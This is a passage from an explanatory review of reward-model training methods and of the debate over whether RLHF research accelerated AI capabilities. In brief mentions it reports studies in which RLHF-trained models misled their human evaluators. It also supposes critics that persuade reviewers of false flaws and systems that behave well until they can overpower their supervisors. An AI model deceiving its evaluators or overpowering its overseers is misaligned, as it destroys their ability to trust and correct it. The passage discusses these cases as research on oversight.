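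The researchers illustrated the method with a task in which each action is a point on a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, so it could fit only part of the surface well. The policy started at the centre, where the reward model was accurate. As the policy moved away, the reward model became less accurate, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Refitting the reward model to the area around the current policy made it accurate there again, and by the third stage the policy was close to the best possible, while ordinary PPO stalled.

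The method also improved language models. On Reddit summaries, a gold model rated a 1-billion-parameter policy's output above the reference summary 62.9% of the time after PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the new method. On chat, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved less, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

It is doubtful how much of this came from the weights. Exact weights vary so widely that a handful of comparisons can dominate, so for language models the researchers flattened them, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more or less likely then changes in weight by less than 1.5%. The method also measures the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy instead of the SFT model, which lets the policy move further. A separate set of single runs on the summaries tested that change alone:

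| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL reference alone produced about two thirds of the full gain. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method. The method adds no information from outside the system. At best, the reward model uses more of its limited capacity for the responses that matter now.

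### Training the judge alongside the policy

Meta trained its mathematics judge on the policy's responses before it began training the policy. Several 2026 methods keep training the judge as the policy changes.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, use one model as both policy and judge. To practise judging, the model scores several responses that existing preference data already rank, and earns a reward for putting them in the right order:

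$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four responses make six pairs, so a ranking that orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly gets a reward of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. For open-ended requests, the model writes eight responses, scores them all, and uses its own scores as the reward in GRPO. It also trains on mathematics and code with rule-checked rewards. Training omits the self-scored requests for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to judge responses before its own scores are used as rewards.

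The researchers compared this with GRPO against a separately trained model judge that stayed fixed:

| Base model | AlpacaEval, fixed judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | AIME, fixed judge | AIME, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning data | 36.2 | 41.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The AlpacaEval gain, as graded by GPT-4o, appeared with all three models. The gain in mathematics was much less consistent, and even for Qwen2.5 it amounted to fewer than three of the 60 AIME problems.

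Lu and colleagues also report that their model became a better judge than the separate one, scoring 85.2 on RewardBench compared with 83.6. But the version that scored 85.2 never graded its own answers to open-ended requests. A version that did grade them, but had no mathematics or code, scored 84.7. Both differences are small, so they are weak evidence for the claim that judging and answering improve each other.

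Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, keep the two models separate and use the results of tasks to correct the judge. Their policies take many steps to finish a task, such as changing a setting on a computer. The judge assesses each step $m$ times, and every verdict $S_{i,j}$ is +1 or −1. The outcome $O$ is +1 if the whole task succeeds and −1 if it fails. The reward for step $i$ is

$$R_i = O + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_{i,j}$$

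and each verdict earns the judge $R_i \times S_{i,j}$. Suppose two of three verdicts approve a step. If the task succeeds, $R_i$ is 1.33, so each approving verdict earns 1.33 and the dissenting one loses as much. If the task fails, $R_i$ is −0.67 and the dissenting verdict is the one that earns a positive reward. Whenever the verdicts differ, then, the outcome decides which of them training reinforces. Good steps in failed attempts push the judge the wrong way, but good steps should be more common in successful attempts, so over many attempts the judge can still learn to recognise them.

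The experiments added one component at a time. In the last row, a language model also rewrites tasks that are too easy or too hard for the policy:

| | Computer tasks | New kinds of computer task | Text game | LiveBench programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 | 16.1 | 39.0 | 31.3 |
| Policy trains, judge fixed | 48.3 | 19.8 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Judge trains too | 49.6 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 |
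| Tasks change too | 52.1 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 43.2 |

Most of the gain came from training the policy against a fixed judge. Training the judge as well added 4.5 points in the text game, but only 0.2 to 1.3 points elsewhere. In programming, where the judge writes tests for the policy's code, this extra training made the judge much better but the policy only slightly better. The share of the judge's LiveBench tests that were correct rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, while the policy gained 1.2 points.

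In RLAnything, policies trained only on the improved judge's verdicts did better than policies trained only on task outcomes. That could make it possible to train on tasks for which nobody has written a checking program. But the judge had itself learned from checked outcomes, which are RLAnything's source of outside information. URPO's outside information comes from preference datasets and answer keys.

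In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every step without either source. Their reward model, R2M, takes an extra input, the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the policy network as it processes a response. After each policy update, R2M rescores each group of responses, treats the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preferred and a rejected response, and trains on the pair. Only a small part of the network changes, so each update takes little compute.

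With Llama 3 8B as the policy, GRPO against the fixed reward model gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 29.5%. R2M raised it to 35.6%, with responses 9% shorter on average. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states gave 32.0%. R2M also raised accuracy on held-out preference data from the original reward model's 72.3% to 78.6%.

One reason a reward model can learn about preferences from its own rankings may be that it makes fewer mistakes when it compares the best and worst responses in a group than when it compares two similar ones. The policy network may also contain knowledge about quality that the reward model lacked. In a related experiment, replacing the hidden states with random noise produced a worse policy than ordinary training did, so the hidden states contributed something. But no one outside the system corrects R2M. If it gives a persuasive but wrong response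 the highest score in a group, the next update trains it to score that response even higher.

### Reward models trained on web text

If labels are scarce, a developer can look for preferences in text that people have already written. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each in two. The reward model learns to score each opening's true continuation above the continuations of other passages in the batch. A batch of 32 passages yields 992 comparisons without human labels.

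Training on 11 million tokens raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points in mathematics. The overall gain depended on the rejected continuations being plausible. When the researchers split passages only at the ends of sentences, more of the rejected continuations came from unrelated pages and were easy to rule out, and the overall gain was only 0.8 points.

The effect on policies was smaller than it first appears. These are scores on the MATH test after GRPO with different reward models:

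| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a random scoring layer | 39.9 | 42.8 |
| The same model after training on web text | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Skywork V2 3B, trained on curated preferences | 43.9 | 46.5 |

For the smaller policy, 13.1 of the 15.2 points gained came from training with a reward model that had not yet learned to score anything. Its scores still carry some information because they depend on a pre-trained network's internal representation of the text. The policy may also have learned the expected answer format. The web text added about 2 points for the smaller policy and 1 for the larger.

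Web text brings in outside information, namely what human writers wrote next, and is cheap enough to train much larger reward models. But the rejected passages are also human writing, taken from the wrong place, so the reward model never learns from the convincing errors that a policy discovers during training. Its scores can also fail when they are used to pick the best of many answers. In a best-of-$n$ test on school mathematics, one version chose worse answers as $n$ grew and eventually did worse than random choice. A penalty on extreme scores prevented this for $n$ up to 32.

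Fan and colleagues suggest training the reward model on web text before ordinary preference data. When they did this with a 3-billion-parameter model, its RewardBench 2 score rose by about 10 points, compared with 6.5 without the web text. Starting from an instruction-tuned model gave a larger gain of 13.1 points.

### Models that judge themselves

The judge would keep pace automatically if the policy could judge itself. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early step in this direction. As Lu and colleagues describe it, a model critiques responses using a set of principles written by people, which makes models less harmful without human preference labels. In self-rewarding language models, which followed in 2024, a model scores several of its own answers, trains to favour the ones it scored highest, and repeats the process. The gains tend to level off because the model's judgement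 can improve more slowly than its answers. A later version, meta-rewarding, also has the model assess its own judgements.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much there is to gain. They define the generation-verification gap as the rise in accuracy when judge $g$ filters the answers of model $f$:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f \text{ filtered by } g) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is average accuracy. A model with 99% accuracy can't have a gap above 1 point, so they also divide the gap on each question by the room left for improvement. If filtering raises one model from 40% to 52% on a question and another from 80% to 86%, the first has the larger gap (12 points against 6), but the second has the larger relative gap (30% against 20%).

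The researchers tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers to each mathematics question. Under nearly every method of judging, the smallest models and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap, although they could solve some of the problems. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and neither did the relative gap under some other methods of judging.

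Song and colleagues also had models judge each other. The gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. So if a policy improves while its judge stays the same, each round of filtering should help less.

A model that judges itself can run out of training signal much sooner than that. Suppose 60 of its 100 answers are right, and it approves all of those and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Training on the approved answers raises its accuracy to 60 out of 70, or 86%. If it keeps judging each kind of answer the same way, it now approves everything it writes, so a second round of filtering removes nothing and the other 14% of its answers stay wrong. Accuracy kept rising in the earlier example because that example assumed every wrong answer had a new chance of being rejected in each round.

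Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's capacity, while the answers became less varied. They also found that different methods of judging catch different mistakes, so combining them can get more out of the same model. But most models gained nothing on questions that require recalling facts, because a model that doesn't know a fact, such as a date, usually can't check it either.

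Newer results are consistent with this. In Meta's experiment, a small Qwen3 model improved at mathematics by judging its own answers, but it improved much more with a larger judge. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference data from URPO, leaving only problems checked by rules and requests the model scored itself, its RewardBench score rose from 57.2 before training to only 62.4, compared with about 85 with preference data. Self-judgement can help a model make better use of what it already knows, but in the URPO experiment the model needed preferences from humans or another outside source to become a good judge.

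### Helping people judge

Retraining the reward model on new human labels works only if the labels are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers from a model after RLHF. A reward model retrained on such judgments would learn to reward the same mistakes.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling as a way round this. Developers train helper models on narrow tasks that people can judge. The helpers then help people judge a harder task, and the model trained on those judgements can help them judge an even harder one. If the task is to write a long report on a new drug, one helper might check the citations while another reruns the statistics. The method relies on each part of the evaluation being easier than the task. Errors can also build up. If each level preserves 95% of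 correct judgements and later levels repair none of the errors, only 77% of them remain after five levels.

A model can help a reviewer by writing a critique that points to a possible flaw, so the reviewer only has to check whether the flaw is real. In an invented example, a reviewer accepts 80% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so each round of training on the accepted answers multiplies the odds of a right answer by only about 1.2. A critic exposes the flaw in 60% of the wrong answers, but also persuades the reviewer that 10% of the right answers are flawed. The reviewer now accepts 72% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones, and each round multiplies the odds by about 2.8. This advantage would disappear if the critic learned to persuade the reviewer of flaws that don't exist.

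DeepSeekMath-V2 is close to a small version of recursive reward modelling, because its meta-verifier checks its verifier. Both learned from mathematicians' grades, so people supplied new information at both levels. But those mathematicians could grade the finished proofs without help. Recursive reward modelling is meant for work that nobody can grade unaided, so the final check would also depend on the AI helpers.

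## Did research on aligning models speed up AI capabilities?

Recursive reward modelling and most other plans for supervising very capable AI systems include RLHF, which is much of why AI safety researchers developed it. But RLHF also helped turn language models into products, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about whether its value for safety justified that.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, defended the work in a January 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Evidence can help show what RLHF added to the products and how soon someone else would have developed it. Whether the research did more good than harm also depends on judgements about what would have happened if it had come later.

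### Why safety researchers built it

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people, perhaps with AI help, to rate its actions by their likely consequences, then train it to take actions they rated highly. He expected serious problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its supervisors. The fixes that interested him also involved learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought that was impractical, and RLHF was partly a way to test whether it was.

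He lists several benefits. Building the basic method lets researchers study its real failures instead of only predicting them. More ambitious proposals, such as recursive reward modelling and debate (in which AI systems argue before a human judge), need much of the same machinery. Safety researchers who avoided all work that made AI useful would have little engineering experience when they needed it.

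The later oversight research took longer than Christiano had hoped. He says in the comments that he expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He finds this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact, because researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF.

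RLHF did bring one benefit when Wen, Zhong and colleagues used it to train small models that misled their human evaluators, the kind of failure Christiano wanted to be able to produce and study. One commenter compared such demonstrations to gain-of-function research on viruses. Christiano replied that a weak model fooling a weak overseer adds nothing to the risk of an AI takeover, though he accepted that some other experiments carry real risks and need outside oversight.

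### What did RLHF add to ChatGPT?

Christiano argued that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had cruder fixes for the most obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling two months after the launch of ChatGPT, because he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano disagreed, since the underlying model had also improved a lot.

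The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two OpenAI models from 2022. According to commenters on Christiano's post, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 had a real but modest advantage. However, the two models may have differed in their training data. Both also learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows only what the reward model and PPO added to a simpler way of using those ratings.

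Measuring average quality may also miss RLHF's main advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which another commenter suggested was preventing bad responses. That could decide whether a company dares to release a product. Suppose two chatbots are equally helpful, but one says something outrageous in one conversation in 10,000 and the other in one in a million. An ordinary benchmark would hardly register the difference. But the investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. At one conversation each, the first chatbot would have 1,300 outrageous conversations a day and the second would have 13.

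Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, showed what happens without RLHF. It became hostile towards some users soon after its release in February 2023. Christiano attributed the hostility to poor training, because Sydney also repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, so the case is weak evidence for either side.

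Some commenters credited ChatGPT's success mostly to its free and convenient chat interface. Christiano also stressed that ChatGPT was built for conversation and that people had not noticed how good language models had become.

The InstructGPT and LIMA experiments mostly support Christiano on average quality, since a better prompt or a small set of good examples achieved much of the same effect as reinforcement learning. But they didn't measure rare, embarrassing failures at the scale of a consumer product, so they don't settle Habryka's main point.

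### How soon would others have developed it?

Christiano was sure that someone would have applied RLHF to language models sooner or later. He pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3 and tried RLHF or something equally good.

Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if people had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no close connection to Christiano. Anthropic didn't count, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind isn't an independent test either, because Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models, moved there in 2019.

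Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or was responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen earlier, so it should be judged by how much earlier it brings the benefits and the harms.

If companies would have developed RLHF themselves by 2022, when they had a product that needed it, then safety researchers who started in 2017 had five extra years to study it without making products arrive sooner. If companies would have taken until 2025, the same research also brought those products forward by three years. Christiano believes the first case is closer to the truth, because his team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value.

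### Was RLHF a reason to build larger models?

In the comments, Christiano says the bigger argument for harm is about safety-minded people helping to train large language models, rather than about RLHF itself. But for Dario Amodei, who oversaw OpenAI's early safety work and now runs Anthropic, training large language models and working on RLHF were closely connected.

In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that RLHF had not worked on GPT-1, and that his group scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study RLHF. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, he called this "the whole reason" for the larger models. If so, RLHF research was responsible for some of the acceleration from GPT-3.

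Alignment research can't have been OpenAI's whole reason for building larger language models. Remmelt Ellen, in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, quotes at length from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The book confirms that Amodei was already telling her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to discuss human values. But it also describes OpenAI's chief scientist wanting to test his ideas about scale, its chief executive wanting the boldest project possible, and Amodei wanting a very large GPT-3 to extend the company's lead.

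Ellen argues from this history that rapid scaling was not inevitable. After GPT-3, the head of AI research at Google urged the company to pool its computing power to train one giant model, but executives did not act until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies also waited for evidence that such models could make money. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

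The history is good evidence that executives at other companies were waiting for a commercial success. It is weaker evidence that this success would have taken years longer without OpenAI, because researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta were already asking for more resources after GPT-3. It is also about scaling language models, so it can't show that leaving out RLHF would have caused the same delay.

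### Days, weeks or years?

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first thought this far too high. He argued that people had been underestimating language models and would have realized it by the release of GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT, so he preferred to ask how much sooner the investment came because of ChatGPT. But Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including spending inside large technology companies, and put the total at $200–500 billion in 2023. Once this was clear, Christiano said he could probably agree with the estimate, which was 2–5% of that total.

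They still disagreed about what the money did. Habryka thought it would go more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does, which made each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also worried about a race between Google and Microsoft, which could make regulation harder. These are the estimates from both sides:

| What would not have happened | Estimated delay | Who made the estimate |
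|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI | Powerful AI a few days later | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI 1–4 weeks later | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI 8–16 weeks later | Habryka |
| The existence of OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT at least a few years later | Ellen |

None of these estimates isolates the effect of RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his figures is a speedup of at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano's view implies a much smaller speedup, because he thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

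All of these numbers are guesses. Christiano's figure for his own work is consistent with his other guess, that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But the calculation doesn't show whether 0.3% is right.

Reasoning models' gains in mathematics seem to have come mostly from rule-based rewards, so learned rewards probably contributed less to recent progress in reasoning than to the appeal of early chatbots. RLHF may still have helped indirectly, because it gave developers experience running reinforcement learning on large language models, and ChatGPT's success attracted money that could pay for later training. Comparing models trained with different rewards would not measure either of these indirect effects.

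### Was an earlier start worth the cost?

Whether the research was worthwhile depends on more than how much it sped up capabilities. Christiano argues that slower progress in 2020 would have led to faster progress later, because if people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less at first and then increase spending abruptly when they learn what it can do. He would prefer that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A developer with $10 billion could make a $1 billion run ten times larger almost at once, but a $10 billion run would already use the whole budget. He also expects most of the useful safety work to come when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He concludes that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

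Ellen objects that early spending also increases the supply of hardware. Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia made more chips, so the money added capacity as well as using up what already existed. He adds that a company racing recklessly could use the same argument. Both effects are plausible, but nobody can observe the world in which AI developed more slowly.

Critics also worry that RLHF gives people false confidence by removing a problem's symptoms and leaving its cause. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak overseers, to see what it might hide. That helps researchers more than customers, who see only the finished product. Ellen argues that RLHF made GPT models superficially safe and so easier to sell, and that the involvement of safety researchers made reckless scaling harder to recognise. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement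 Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) calls RLHF and its variant with AI feedback "woefully insufficient" for safety.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) are more specific about which problems will remain. They treat some problems, such as careless or unrepresentative labellers, as tractable because better RLHF could solve them. They call a problem fundamental if fully solving it would require something other than RLHF. Examples include people's inability to judge very difficult tasks, the risk that a model misleads them, and the impossibility of representing a diverse society with a single reward function. They recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards and disclosing enough about its use for outsiders to audit it.

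This is compatible with much of Christiano's defence, since he also expected simple RLHF to fail on tasks that people can't judge. He disagrees with critics who think those failures make the whole approach a dead end. Fundamental limits don't show that the research was a mistake, but they do mean that a better-behaved chatbot is poor evidence that the harder problems are nearly solved.

### When alignment is also a selling point

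Bai and colleagues saw the overlap between safety and capability as an advantage, because developers who care little about safety still have a reason to train a large model to be helpful and harmless if doing so also improves its abilities. Critics see the same improvement as a reason to count RLHF as capabilities research.

To distinguish safety progress from capability gains, *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that researchers report how closely their safety measures correlate with general capability. It also recommends that developers not claim a model is safer unless its safety has improved independently of capability. GPT-4's RLHF may meet this standard for truthfulness, since it raised the model's TruthfulQA score but not its exam scores.

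An alignment method can speed up investment in AI even if it doesn't make models more capable. *SuperHF* (2023) presents a simpler alternative to RLHF and reports better safety scores with no significant change in capability. But it acknowledges that making alignment easier could make chatbots more usable, add to the hype about AI and accelerate investment.

Researchers can easily find reasons to approve of their own work. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways such work could help alignment haven't happened yet, which makes almost any conclusion defensible. Christiano agrees that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own research and supports outside scrutiny. Ellen says his own case against Anthropic's founders is not a balanced analysis.

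By 2025, Amodei had concluded that alignment and capability were too intertwined for anyone to work on only one. He thought researchers could do more good through an organisation's decisions about what to study and when to release it. His experience at OpenAI shows how much that depends on who makes the decisions. According to Ellen, Amodei wanted the company to scale its models quickly and delay releasing them, but OpenAI soon turned GPT-3 into a commercial product.
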